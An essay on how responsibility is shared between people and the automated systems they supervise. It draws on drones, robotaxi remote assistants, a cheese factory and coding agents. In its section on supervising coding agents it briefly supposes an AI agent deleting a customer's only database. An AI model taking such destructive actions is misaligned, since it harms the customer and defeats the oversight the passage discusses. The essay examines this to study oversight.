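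Automation bias, or trusting a machine too much, is therefore not the only way to misuse one. These students had their own view of each item and learned at once whether they were right. A supervisor who rarely has an independent view or immediate feedback might behave differently. Most of the students were also studying engineering, and accepting a faulty rectangle put no lives at risk.

After using each system, the students rated statements about how much they had relied on it and whether they could have done as well without it. The answers gave a score for felt responsibility from 1 to 7. Students with the hard task averaged 2.5 after using the accurate system and 4.3 after using the less accurate one. Across both experiments, the groups that contributed more also felt they had contributed more. But their ratings depended more on how good they thought the system was than on how much they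 actually contributed.

None of these statements used the word "responsible", but another said that a human who used the system "remains responsible for the classification process". For the accurate system, students with the hard task gave this statement an average rating of 4.3, compared with 2.5 for their own contribution. Douer and Meyer rescaled the answers and found that the two kinds of rating followed a similar pattern. However, the original ratings suggest that people can think they contributed little to a decision and still think that a person should answer for it.

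### Why a low score does not excuse one failure

The students were right to separate the two. Suppose the drone recommends attacks on half of the objects it sees, and one recommended target in a thousand is an ambulance. An operator who vetoes only the attacks on ambulances scores about 0.006, and one who approves every recommended attack scores 0. The scores are almost identical, although the first operator prevents every wrongful attack and the second prevents none.

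The two look so similar because entropy depends on how often things happen, not on how much they matter. We would blame a lifeguard for watching a swimmer drown, even though a lifeguard on a quiet beach changes very little on an average day. We would also blame an operator who has 35 seconds and a working abort button but does nothing. Improving the drone so that it mistakes an ambulance for a truck only once in a million attacks would lower the operator's score further, even though the operator could abort just as easily.

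Douer and Meyer say that their scores are averages and don't assess a single past event. The average is more useful before anything has happened. If an army claims that its operators control a weapon but their score is zero, it should explain why they are there. A good reason might be that they are watching for a rare disaster, but then the army should check that they would notice one.

For single events, Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, proposed two more measures. One is the person's share of the information behind the decision. To find it, we calculate the probability that an object is a target from the machine's information alone, from the person's alone, and from both together. If the combined estimate is much closer to the person's than to the machine's, most of the useful information came from the person. The exact formula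 uses D, a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities:

Share = D(combined, machine) / [D(combined, machine) + D(combined, person)]

The other measure is how reasonable the person's action was. It compares the action's expected value with that of the best action available. The best action scores 1, and a much worse one scores close to 0.

In one worked example, a machine classifies an object as a signal. The chance that the object is a signal is 72% based on the machine's classification alone, 1% based on the person's observation alone, and 8% based on both, so the person's share of the information is 79%. The expected value is 7.6 points for rejecting the object and −8.4 for accepting it, so the person rejects it, which scores 1 for reasonableness. The object turns out to be a signal. The person did nothing wrong, even though they supplied most of the information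 behind a mistake that lost them 20 points.

By contrast, the drone operator who recognised the ambulance supplied almost all of the important information, and letting the attack continue was clearly unreasonable. Both measures match the verdict we would reach without them.

Douer and Meyer's measure works less well for an operator who was looking at a phone. They judge an action by the information the person had at the time, and this operator knew only that a reliable drone was attacking something, so doing nothing would look entirely reasonable. The same calculation would tend to excuse Vasquez, who was looking down when the Uber car detected Herzberg. The measure doesn't account for what people should have known, but an investigator could correct this by using the information an attentive supervisor would have had.

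The reasonableness score also depends on the units used for costs and benefits. In one borderline case, the slightly worse option scores 78%. If every payoff were multiplied by ten, as if we were counting in dimes instead of dollars, the same option would score less than 10%. A court should be wary of the score because it can change this much without any change in the facts.

### An operator who trusted the alarm

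In *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019) compared the average score with workers' judgements at an Israeli cheese factory with 30 milk tanks. When a tank runs empty, an alert appears in the control room and the operator presses a button to flush the tank with detergent. About once a month, a faulty sensor triggers the alert while there is still milk in the tank, and flushing it ruins the milk.

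A wrong flush costs an average of 5,040 shekels. The operator can walk over to the tank and look inside, but this takes 15 minutes and costs 750 shekels in lost production. The alert is right 99.975% of the time, so even if the operator thinks the tank is full, trusting the alert has an expected cost of about 11 shekels, compared with about 748 for checking. The best policy is therefore to follow every alert, which gives the operator a score of 0.

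The researchers told five employees about an accident in which an operator, on a busy morning, followed a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. The shift supervisor had filled the tank half an hour earlier but was out of the control room. One of the five, a control room operator, thought the operator in the story bore little responsibility. The other four, including the quality assurance manager and the chief financial officer, thought the operator was fully responsible.

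In another story, the operator doubted a correct alert and went to check it. Three of the same four employees held the operator responsible for the delay, although most of the group thought checking was the right thing to do. Operators in this factory could apparently expect to be held responsible whether they trusted an alert or doubted it.

The managers were partly right about the ruined milk. A full tank usually lasts about four hours, so an alert after half an hour was almost certainly false, and the operator could have found this out by calling the supervisor. The score of 0 doesn't reflect this because it treats the alert like any other. But the factory has about 144 alerts a day, and the operator had no obvious reason to call about this one. A display showing when each tank was last filled would have exposed the fault, but the operator was not responsible for installing one.

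Douer and colleagues had only five respondents and call their evidence anecdotal. It doesn't establish how managers usually behave, but it shows how someone can follow the best available policy and still take all the blame when it fails.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the operator of a complex system can absorb blame for its failure, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. People blame the nearest operator, who had only limited control over the system. This protects the technology's reputation and draws attention away from those who designed and managed it.

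One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained out. Backup pipes should have supplied more, but someone had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this.

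The operators had no direct display of how much cooling water there was, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which had started automatically. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

Less than two weeks later, a *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed the accident primarily on human error. A presidential commission later described serious problems with the plant's design and management, but also wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident "except for human failures". The managers had known for weeks that the pipe was causing trouble and had chosen not to shut down the reactor to fix it.

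These operators overrode a working safety system, which is much more than failing to veto something, and Elish accepts that this made the accident worse. They only partly met the two conditions for responsibility, because they had some control but lacked the knowledge to use it well. They lacked that knowledge largely because of how other people had designed the control room. It was accurate to say that the operators had made a serious mistake, but unfair to leave out the part that design played.

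After the Uber crash, too, blame fell at first on the operator. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault and that the safety driver, Vasquez, might face charges. Two months later, the NTSB reported in its preliminary findings that Uber had disabled the Volvo's emergency braking. Vasquez is a less sympathetic example than the operators at Three Mile Island, because she could have seen the danger by looking at the road. But even when an operator deserves some blame, people can overlook what others contributed.

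Operators don't always become what Elish calls "moral crumple zones", taking the blame for failures they had little control over. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the accidents became public only after months of investigation, and that the technicians had no way of knowing about the fault. The Patriot crews who shot down friendly aircraft also escaped punishment. Elish's cases show that this kind of blame occurs, but she chose them to illustrate the idea, so they don't show how common it is.

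### Who people blame when a driver and a car both make mistakes

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and six colleagues tested this with thousands of Americans, who read about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver, whose job was to monitor the first and correct any mistakes. Either driver could be a person or a machine.

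In some of the stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver wrongly swerved into the pedestrian. Participants mostly blamed the second driver, whether it was a person or a machine, so they were willing to blame a machine when it alone was at fault. In the first study, a driver who had made a mistake received about 64 points more blame on a 100-point scale than one who had not.

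In the other stories, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to intervene, so both had made a mistake. Participants in all five studies blamed the person more than the machine for these mistakes, though the gap varied widely.

| Study | Participants | What they read | Extra blame for the person, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short descriptions of cars with two drivers | 16.9 |
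| 2 | 382 | The same, with comparisons to cars with one driver | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | Dilemmas between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Stories that looked like newspaper articles | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000 | The same articles as in Study 4 | 2.6 |

Studies 1 to 4 used volunteers from an online marketplace for small paid tasks, whereas Study 5 used a representative sample of the US population. Studies 4 and 5 were otherwise the same, so the change in participants probably explains most of the drop in the gap from 10.7 points to 2.6. The larger studies of the general public deserve more weight as evidence of public opinion, and a gap of 2.6 points is small. People in Study 5 still put substantial blame on the machine when it was the main driver, giving it about 66 points.

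Whether the person was driving or supervising made little consistent difference to how much they were blamed. This is surprising, because we might expect people to mostly blame the main driver for creating the danger, or the second driver for missing the last chance to prevent it.

The gap in blame between the person and the machine seems to arise mainly because people blame the machine less when it shares control with a human. In Study 2, the machine received about 76 points of blame when it drove alone, and about 60 when it made the same mistake with a human supervisor who failed to correct it.

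Awad and Levine worry that juries will be too lenient towards carmakers for the same reason. They note that before the 1960s, American carmakers often escaped liability for injuries to occupants because people blamed the driver, until new laws forced carmakers to design cars that protected occupants in a crash. They think governments may again have to set safety standards instead of leaving them to juries.

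A weakness of their comparison is that the manufacturer is responsible for both the driving and the lack of any backup when a machine drives alone, but only for the driving when a human supervises. Participants might reasonably have blamed the manufacturer for two failures in the first case and one in the second. The jury in *Benavides*, which heard much more evidence than a short article could contain, also gave Tesla a third of the fault and ordered it to pay punitive damages. One verdict can't establish what juries will usually do, but it shows that a manufacturer can be found partly at fault even when the driver was careless.

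### Too much blame or too little?

To say that people blame supervisors too much, we need to know how much blame would be right. That amount need not be the same for the person and the machine. A driver, unlike a car, can be morally blameworthy for ignoring a pedestrian, so part of the gap in the experiments may be justified. We can't use the ResQu score to set the right amount either, since someone with a score close to zero can be fully to blame for ignoring an ambulance.

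A better standard is whether the supervisor met the control and knowledge conditions. By that standard, the cheese factory's managers probably blamed the operator too much, because nothing distinguished the false alert from thousands of correct ones. Early coverage of Three Mile Island also blamed the operators too much. In both cases, the operators had the means to act but poor information, and people who learned the outcome later could easily forget how little the operators had known.

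The driving experiments provide weaker evidence of excessive blame. They compared different kinds of car and driver, but not a supervisor who had two seconds to react with one who had thirty, so they can't show whether people would excuse a supervisor who had no real chance to intervene. Their clearest result is that people blame a machine less when a human could have corrected it, which is better evidence that manufacturers get too little blame than that drivers get too much.

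Blaming manufacturers more wouldn't require us to blame supervisors any less, because each is responsible for their own mistakes.

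## What changes when one person watches many machines or can only advise?

The drone operator had one drone to watch and a button that stopped it. Automation saves little money if every machine needs its own supervisor, so companies often give one person many machines, or have people help only when a machine signals for help. A supervisor watching many machines may be looking at the wrong one when a problem occurs, and one who can only advise may see the danger but be unable to stop the machine.

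### How many machines can one person manage?

Engineers call the number of machines one person can manage "fan-out", an idea that the computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich developed for robots in the early 2000s. It depends on two lengths of time. Neglect time is how long a machine can work unattended before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time is how long a person needs to put it right. The formula is:

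Fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a groundskeeper looks after the robot mowers on a golf course. Each mower runs for 18 minutes before it gets stuck, and takes two minutes to free. While one mower is running, the groundskeeper has time to free nine others, so the fan-out is 18 / 2 + 1 = 10.

The groundskeeper could manage at most ten mowers, and only if they got stuck one after another and stood side by side. Real machines need help at unpredictable times, so sometimes two need it at once and one has to wait. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, where requests arrive at random and vary in length, the average wait is about as long as one job if the person is busy half the time, and nine times as long if the person is busy 90% of the time. At 90%, the groundskeeper's two-minute jobs would wait an average of 18 minutes.

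An operator can usually leave a stuck mower until later, but not an armed drone. Suppose the drone operator now supervises four drones, and each locks on to a different ambulance 60 seconds before impact. The operator needs 15 seconds to examine each picture, and an abort still takes ten seconds. The operator recognises the first ambulance with 45 seconds left, the second with 30 and the third with 15, and aborts all three strikes in time. The operator recognises the fourth ambulance only as the drone hits it.

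The abort command worked and the operator was busy throughout, so blaming the operator for the fourth ambulance would be unfair. The result would have been the same if the first three targets had been real radar trucks, because the operator would still have had to check them. Whoever gave one operator four drones that could all attack at once has to explain the loss.

### Waymo's remote assistants

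Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has remote assistants who help its cars. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked Waymo and six other companies about this work. At a Senate hearing on 4 February, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the assistants give guidance but "do not remotely drive the vehicles", according to The Straits Times' *Waymo admits its robotaxis call Filipino 'response agents' for help* (2026). He also confirmed that some of them work in the Philippines.

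Waymo gave more detail in a letter of 17 February, which the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published with the other companies' replies. When a car encounters something ambiguous, it sends a request, and the system assigns it to a free agent with the right training. The agent answers a question or suggests a path, such as one around an obstacle. The car's software can use or reject the suggestion, and it keeps control of the steering and brakes. The agent then waits for a request from another car. Nobody watches the cars between requests. Waymo says that the software resolves most of its questions before an agent answers.

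Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time, and roughly half of its agents were in the Philippines. Its fleet had just over 3,000 cars, or about 43 for each agent on duty. The true ratio was probably lower, since some cars would have been charging or parked, but Waymo declined to disclose it. In November, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) described a recall that suggests the fleet has since grown to 4,488 cars.

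A ratio of 43 cars to one person may be quite manageable if the person only answers occasional questions, though it would be alarming if they had to watch 43 screens. If each request took 20 seconds, the agents would have no time left once every car sent one about every 14 minutes. Requests would start to queue at well below that rate, and the ratio would be far too high if something made all the cars ask at once.

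Senator Edward J. Markey was especially worried about the overseas agents. Waymo's median one-way signal delay was 150 milliseconds for American centres and 250 for those abroad. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), his office's report on the seven companies, cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but notes that nobody has established a safe limit for remote advice.

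The extra tenth of a second probably matters little for advice. Waymo says only that the whole exchange, including the agent's time to look and respond, takes "a matter of seconds" on average. At 30 mph, a car travels 11 feet in 250 milliseconds and 220 feet in five seconds. An agent in either country would respond too slowly to prevent a collision, so Waymo leaves emergency braking to the car.

### Bad advice

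On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The bus had flashing red lights and two extended stop arms. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, the car then sent an agent the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus without hurting anyone.

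The agent was in Novi, Michigan, so neither a foreign driving licence nor the longer delay from the Philippines can explain this mistake. The agent may have had a poor picture or answered too quickly. The investigation is still open, and how much the agent is to blame depends on what the screen showed.

Markey's office sees the incident as evidence against the companies' assurances that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. That seems right for questions like this one, which the car sent because its own evidence was unclear. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there, but it is much harder for the software to reject an answer when it has no clear evidence to check it against. In Austin, the car had stopped correctly, and the advice made things worse.

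Advisers can greatly affect what happens without touching the controls. Suppose a lorry driver is reversing into a yard and a colleague behind the lorry, without looking, calls out that the way is clear. If the lorry hits someone, the colleague must answer for the careless advice. The driver may also have to explain why they relied on it, especially if the person was visible in the mirror.

In Waymo's case, software takes the driver's place. Waymo wrote to Markey that its driving system is "responsible for all real-time driving tasks", but we can't blame software for acting on bad advice. The people who designed, tested and approved the software have to explain why one wrong word of advice was enough to make a car pass a school bus.

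The agent's mistake also doesn't explain the wider pattern. Austin's school district recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars near school buses. In November 2026, the federal road safety regulator began examining whether Waymo's software fix had worked, because most of the incidents it was reviewing happened after the company said the fix was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo said it had improved the cars' behaviour around buses and had received no citations since March.

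An agent who gives correct advice is not at fault if the car rejects it. If the agent carelessly suggests a path that would hit a cyclist and the car rejects it, there is no injury to blame the agent for, but a supervisor would still have good reason to retrain them.

A remote driver bears much more responsibility than someone who only advises. Tesla told Markey that its operators can, as a last resort, drive a car at up to 10 mph. An operator who does this and hits a pedestrian in plain view is about as responsible as a driver in the car would be, provided that the video is up to date and the brakes respond. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff briefly do more than advise, by moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February it had used the tool only in training.

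### Late advice

An agent can also cause trouble by answering too late. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send an agent a request to confirm that it is safe to go.

Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and the agents fell behind. Some cars waited at dark intersections for an answer, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

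The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area, some of them caused by ordinary traffic. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires.

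Fan-out helps explain how this could happen so quickly. Suppose a car normally needs 20 seconds of help after every 14 minutes of driving, but in a blackout needs it after every two. The fan-out drops from 43 cars per agent to seven. Five hundred cars would then keep about 71 agents busy without a break, roughly as many as Waymo had on duty worldwide two months later. The request times are invented, but any supervisor who can manage many machines only because they rarely need help is vulnerable to an event that affects all of them at once.

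In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith suggested that a poor system for sorting requests could make the delays even worse than a shortage of staff would. Some of the robotaxis were blocking others, so helping the car at the back of a jam might achieve nothing until someone had helped the car at the front. An agent who sees one request at a time can't know which car is at the front.

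The outage also shows that an adviser can end up in the loop. Under Baum and Laux's test, the agent is not in the loop when the car resolves its own question and drives on. But when a car waits at an intersection until an agent says "go", the agent is in the loop, even though Waymo describes the work as giving advice. The agent can keep the car there by not answering, but may not know about the car because its request is still in the queue.

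An agent who chats with a colleague instead of answering a car's request is to blame for the delay, but not one who is busy helping one car while fifty others wait. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem seemed to be an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The two are not fully separate, because the software decided when to ask for help and what to do while waiting. However, managers could have changed both of those behaviors, while the agents had no control over them.

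Waymo called the blackout a "novel challenge" and said its cars had no notable trouble during the first few hours. The size of the surge in requests may well have been hard to predict, but power cuts are familiar, and some signals had been dark since noon. Managers could have limited the number of cars on the road until they knew the agents could keep up. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in these requests and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it reduces the number of available cars or brings in more staff when its assistants are too busy.

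Outsiders cannot easily check whether these companies have enough staff. All seven refused to tell Markey how often their cars receive help, and Waymo would not give San Francisco's supervisors its ratio of agents to cars. Outsiders need those figures to calculate the fan-out.

### People who supervise software agents

Programmers who use AI coding agents face a similar problem. By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, needs the user's approval before each action, which puts the user in the loop. Users can instead let it approve its own actions and interrupt it when they see a problem, which puts them on the loop.

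Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions. New users gave the agent full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with at least 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times.

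These figures fit a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. They don't show that experienced users supervise better. Experienced users might interrupt more because they notice more mistakes, or because they give the agent harder tasks and let it make more mistakes before they look.

When the agent does ask for permission, users agree 93% of the time, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. This doesn't prove that they approve without reading, since most requests may be harmless. To tell, we would have to know which requests they refused, as with the vetoes in Douer and Meyer's model. The programmer Simon Willison argued in August 2026 that people who have to click "OK" every few steps will not keep an agent safe, because they tire of it. He preferred an automatic check, but pointed out that the one he was discussing would not have prevented the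 action in 11% of cases.

A user who lets an agent run can also supervise several at once. Half of Claude Code's turns last less than about 45 seconds, so a user who spends 45 seconds checking each one has a fan-out of two. By January 2026, the longest turns lasted more than 45 minutes. If a user spent five minutes checking after each 45-minute turn, the fan-out would be ten, and with one minute it would be 46. The formula includes how long a person spends on each machine but not whether they notice anything, so quick, careless checking raises the fan-out.

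Programmers who work for themselves can't blame a manager for how many agents they supervise. They decide how many to run, whether to approve each step, and which files an agent can change. If a programmer gives ten agents access to the only copy of a customer's database and doesn't notice when one deletes it, having too much work to check is a poor excuse. It is a much better excuse for an employee whose boss requires ten agents and allows one minute per check.

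### Which duties pass to the organisation

Waymo, not its agents, decides how many cars are on the road, how many agents are on duty, and how long a car waits for an answer. The company is also responsible for planning for a day when many cars need help at once. Particular managers make these decisions, so holding "the company" responsible should not replace asking who approved the staffing. The same managers have to decide what a car does if no answer comes, including when the connection fails. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) reports that in July 2026, after more Waymo cars had stalled in San Francisco, Congressman Kevin Mullin proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews.

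The agent still has to look carefully at the picture before answering, and should say so if the picture is too unclear to judge. These duties are narrower than a driver's, because the agent doesn't have to watch a car that hasn't asked for help. But they apply to every request, including the hundredth easy one in a shift.

The company can make even these duties harder to carry out. Waymo measures its agents on correctness and speed, and when they make mistakes it immediately withdraws their certification until they retrain. That may encourage care, but an agent with a long queue and a speed target also has a reason to answer before looking properly. If the agent in Michigan needed another ten seconds to recognise the school bus, Waymo should have made it safe for the agent to take that time, and kept the car where it was.

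## Who answers for what a machine does after communication is lost?

A robotaxi that gets no answer from its remote assistant can usually stay where it is, but a drone can't stay in the air for long, so somebody has to decide in advance what it will do if it loses contact. Pilots use the term "lost link" for the loss of the communication through which an operator monitors or commands a remote machine. Even the most alert and skilful operator can't stop the machine once the link is lost.

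### What can fail

A remote operator depends on two data streams. One carries the picture and instrument readings from the machine, and the other carries commands back to it. Either can fail while the other still works.

Suppose the armed drone's picture freezes but commands still get through. The operator can abort the strike but can't see whether there is a reason to. This resembles Miller's hardest weapons, which people can stop but whose targets they have no time to judge. But the answer here is often easy. If the radar truck will still be there in an hour, an operator who notices the frozen picture should call off the attack, and one who continues without seeing the target has to explain why the attack couldn't wait.

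If the operator still has live video but commands don't get through, they can't stop the machine, just as if the abort button were broken, though they might still be able to warn people near the road. If the video fails too, they don't know whether there is anyone to warn.

Delay is harder to notice. In the original case, the operator had 35 seconds to press the button after recognising the ambulance. If either the picture or the operator's command arrives 20 seconds late, the operator has only 15 seconds. If both are 20 seconds late, the operator would have to press the button five seconds before recognising the ambulance. The screen might look normal throughout, so the operator could believe they were still in control.

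### Why the question moves back to the launch

A lost link removes one premise of the clear case, the working means to intervene, so the argument for holding someone responsible has to start earlier:

1. After the link fails, the operator can't change what the machine does.
2. People are not responsible for failing to do what they couldn't do, unless they are responsible for being unable to do it.
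3. What the machine does next depends on its mission, its location and its settings, which people chose while they still had control.
4. Those people could have chosen differently, and could have foreseen that the link might fail.

The people who made these choices must therefore answer for what the machine does, as far as they could have foreseen it.

The exception in the second step covers an operator who caused the loss of communication, perhaps by flying behind a hill after being told not to. The fourth step is the most likely to be false. To foresee the harm, the people who launch a drone need to know roughly how likely the link is to fail, what the drone will do then, and who might be in its way. If the manufacturer told them that the drone would return and it flew on instead, they have a good excuse, and the manufacturer has to explain the mistake.

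The operator still has work to do after the link fails. They can try a backup radio, tell air traffic control where the drone is probably heading, and clear people from the place where it should land. An operator who neglects these tasks is at fault, even though they couldn't have steered the drone.

### What a drone does on its own

Suppose a surveyor is flying a small drone over a quarry and the link fails. A typical lost-link procedure has four stages.

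The controller sends the drone frequent messages, and if none arrives for a set time, the drone treats the link as lost and begins the procedure. A timeout of half a second might interrupt the drone's work whenever it passed behind a heap of gravel, while a timeout of 30 seconds would let it fly 300 metres, at 10 metres per second, with nobody in control.

The drone then holds its position for a while in case the link comes back. If it doesn't, the drone climbs to a set height, flies to its home point (usually where it took off) and lands. If the battery is too low for the journey, the drone may have to land wherever it is.

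The manufacturer decides which of these settings people can change and supplies the defaults. The surveyor, or the surveyor's employer, chooses the rest. If the return height is 30 metres and a 40-metre crane stands on the route home, the drone may hit it. The surveyor should be the first to explain the collision, because checking the route for obstacles is part of preparing the flight. But the quarry manager may have moved the crane that morning without telling anyone, or the drone may have failed to apply the height the surveyor entered.

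No fail-safe action is safe in every situation. Returning home is a bad choice if home is a ship that has since moved, and landing at once is a bad choice over a motorway. Somebody has to compare the options for each flight rather than rely on the default.

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration's Part 107 rules for small civilian drones make the "remote pilot in command" directly responsible for the flight and give that pilot final authority over it. The pilot must check before takeoff that the control links work. The pilot must also ensure that the drone would pose no undue hazard to people, other aircraft or property if they lost control of it "for any reason".

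This duty begins before the flight, so a pilot can't answer a complaint about the crane by saying the radio failed. The rule assigns role responsibility but doesn't make the pilot blameworthy for every accident. The word "undue" allows for a pilot who planned carefully but was unlucky.

### When the fail-safe fails

As Mark notes in *What Happens When a Drone Loses Its Way?*, drones normally return automatically when the link fails. In late January 2017, a US Army unit launched a Shadow drone on a training flight from Fort Huachuca, in southern Arizona, and it did not return after the link failed. More than a week later, a hiker found it in a tree near Evergreen, Colorado, about 630 miles away.

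On 2 August 2010, operators at a base in southern Maryland lost contact with a Navy Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, a little over an hour into a test flight. The helicopter should have followed its return procedure, but it flew about 23 miles towards Washington and entered the restricted airspace around the capital. The operators eventually regained control and landed it safely. The Navy blamed a software problem and grounded its other Fire Scouts.

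Even a perfect return route would not have helped if the aircraft couldn't follow it. The Fire Scout's operators could only keep trying to restore the link, which they did. Those who had tested the software, and those who had relied on it when approving flights so close to Washington, had more to explain. They could have asked for a second safeguard that didn't depend on the same software, such as a device that would bring the helicopter down over the sea.

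Responsibility for the Shadow's flight depends largely on why it didn't turn back. If someone entered the wrong home point, that person would be at fault. If a part that had passed every inspection broke in flight, there might be nobody to blame, though the Army would still owe people in Colorado an explanation.

### Returning, finishing an attack or choosing a new one

If an armed drone loses its communication link on the way to a radar truck, responsibility for what it does next depends largely on how much of that a person had already decided.

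If the drone turns back along its planned route and hits a light aircraft, the planners have to answer for the route. They are to blame if the route crossed a busy flight path and they hadn't told air traffic control, but they may have done nothing wrong if the other pilot had strayed into closed airspace. Either way, the operator who lost the link thirty minutes earlier can add little to their explanation, unless the operator also planned the route.

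The drone might instead finish the attack. If the operator had already selected the truck and the link fails 30 seconds before impact, they are in much the same position as a soldier who has fired a shell. They are responsible for choosing that target, given what they knew or should have known. If an ambulance pulls up beside the truck ten seconds before impact, the operator cannot see it or call off the attack. It would be unfair to blame them unless they should have expected an ambulance, for example because ambulances had been stopping there all morning.

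The operator's decision becomes less reliable the longer the drone flies without a link. A truck that was alone at noon may have a queue of refugees beside it by 12.20. The planner can limit this risk by setting the drone to abort if it hasn't reached the target within a minute of losing the link. If the planner sets no limit, they have in effect decided that what the operator saw at noon is good enough for the whole flight.

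In the most troubling case, the drone can't find the truck, searches for another target and attacks an ambulance. Somebody allowed the drone to search without a link, even though nobody selected the ambulance. A commander who allowed such a search over a town has to explain why, while one who allowed it over desert that was thoroughly checked for civilians has a better defence. The operator may have a complete defence if, according to the manual, the drone would go home.

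Philosophers disagree about whether a commander who only sets such limits has enough control to be responsible for each death. But the commander did control whether to take the risk and can be blamed for taking it recklessly.

These cases can overlap. A drone that is chasing the truck may lose sight of it behind some trees, lock on to a similar vehicle on the other side, and attack that one, which the operator never selected. If the developers knew that this happened often, they should have made the drone break off the attack when its identification of the target was uncertain.

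### Finishing the attack in Ukraine

This question arises in practice in Ukraine, where small attack drones often lose their video and control signals as they approach a target, because they are flying low and the target may carry a jammer. Final guidance, also called terminal guidance, is meant to solve this problem. The operator marks a vehicle on the screen while the picture is still good, and a computer on the drone tracks the vehicle and steers the drone into it even if the link fails.

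In a March 2025 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kateryna Bondar estimated that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. At those rates, an army needs five to ten ordinary drones per hit, but fewer than two with autonomous navigation. In July 2025, the drone software company Auterion said it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits by the end of the year.

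At 60 mph, a drone covers the last kilometre in about 37 seconds. The operator chose the vehicle and saw it less than a minute before impact, so it makes sense to hold them responsible for the choice. Whether they are also responsible for the tracking depends on their training. An operator who knows that the tracker tends to jump between vehicles parked close together shouldn't mark a truck parked next to a bus.

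Some drones fly much further without an operator's help. After Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases in June 2025, its security service said that drones that had lost their signal used artificial intelligence to continue along planned routes. Planners had chosen the bases and aircraft long before the attack. An airfield full of bombers changes more slowly than a village street and has fewer civilians, so a decision made in advance remains sound for longer.

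### What happened with the Kargu-2 in Libya?

The best-known report of a weapon choosing its own targets is much less certain. In March 2021, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya wrote that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had pursued Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops a year earlier. Drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a small Turkish attack drone, had hunted the troops and their supply convoys, according to the panel. It added that the weapons were programmed to attack without needing a data connection to their operator.

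The panel did not establish that a drone had killed people on its own initiative, although some newspapers took this to mean that one had done so for the first time. A weapon that can attack without a link doesn't necessarily do so every time, and the panel described the attacks as remote, which suggests that operators may have been involved. It did not identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2. The chief executive of STM, the manufacturer, later said that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. STM had an obvious interest in saying so, but the panel published nothing that refutes it.

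At least three things could have happened. An operator may have flown the drone into a target by video, marked a vehicle and let the drone finish the attack, or sent it to search an area for anything that looked like a target. The operator chose the victim in the first two cases but not in the third. To tell which happened, an investigator would need the drone's records of its mode, link and target selection, or a witness who had controlled it. Without either, we can still ask the commanders why they used such a weapon, but we can't determine whether a particular operator could have prevented a particular death.

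### Jamming and links that were already poor

An enemy who jams a drone helps cause whatever it does next, but that doesn't make the enemy morally responsible for it. Soldiers may jam a drone because it is about to kill them, and they are not to blame if the people who launched it had set it to look for another target if it lost contact. They would be to blame if they fed it false position signals to steer it into a hospital.

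Jamming also does little to excuse the side that launched the drone, since armies expect it. They should also expect an enemy to interfere with satellite navigation, which many drones need to return. A return route that worked in training may therefore fail when the drone loses contact in combat. In a letter about US policy on autonomous weapons, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that foreign adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded systems to trigger incidents.

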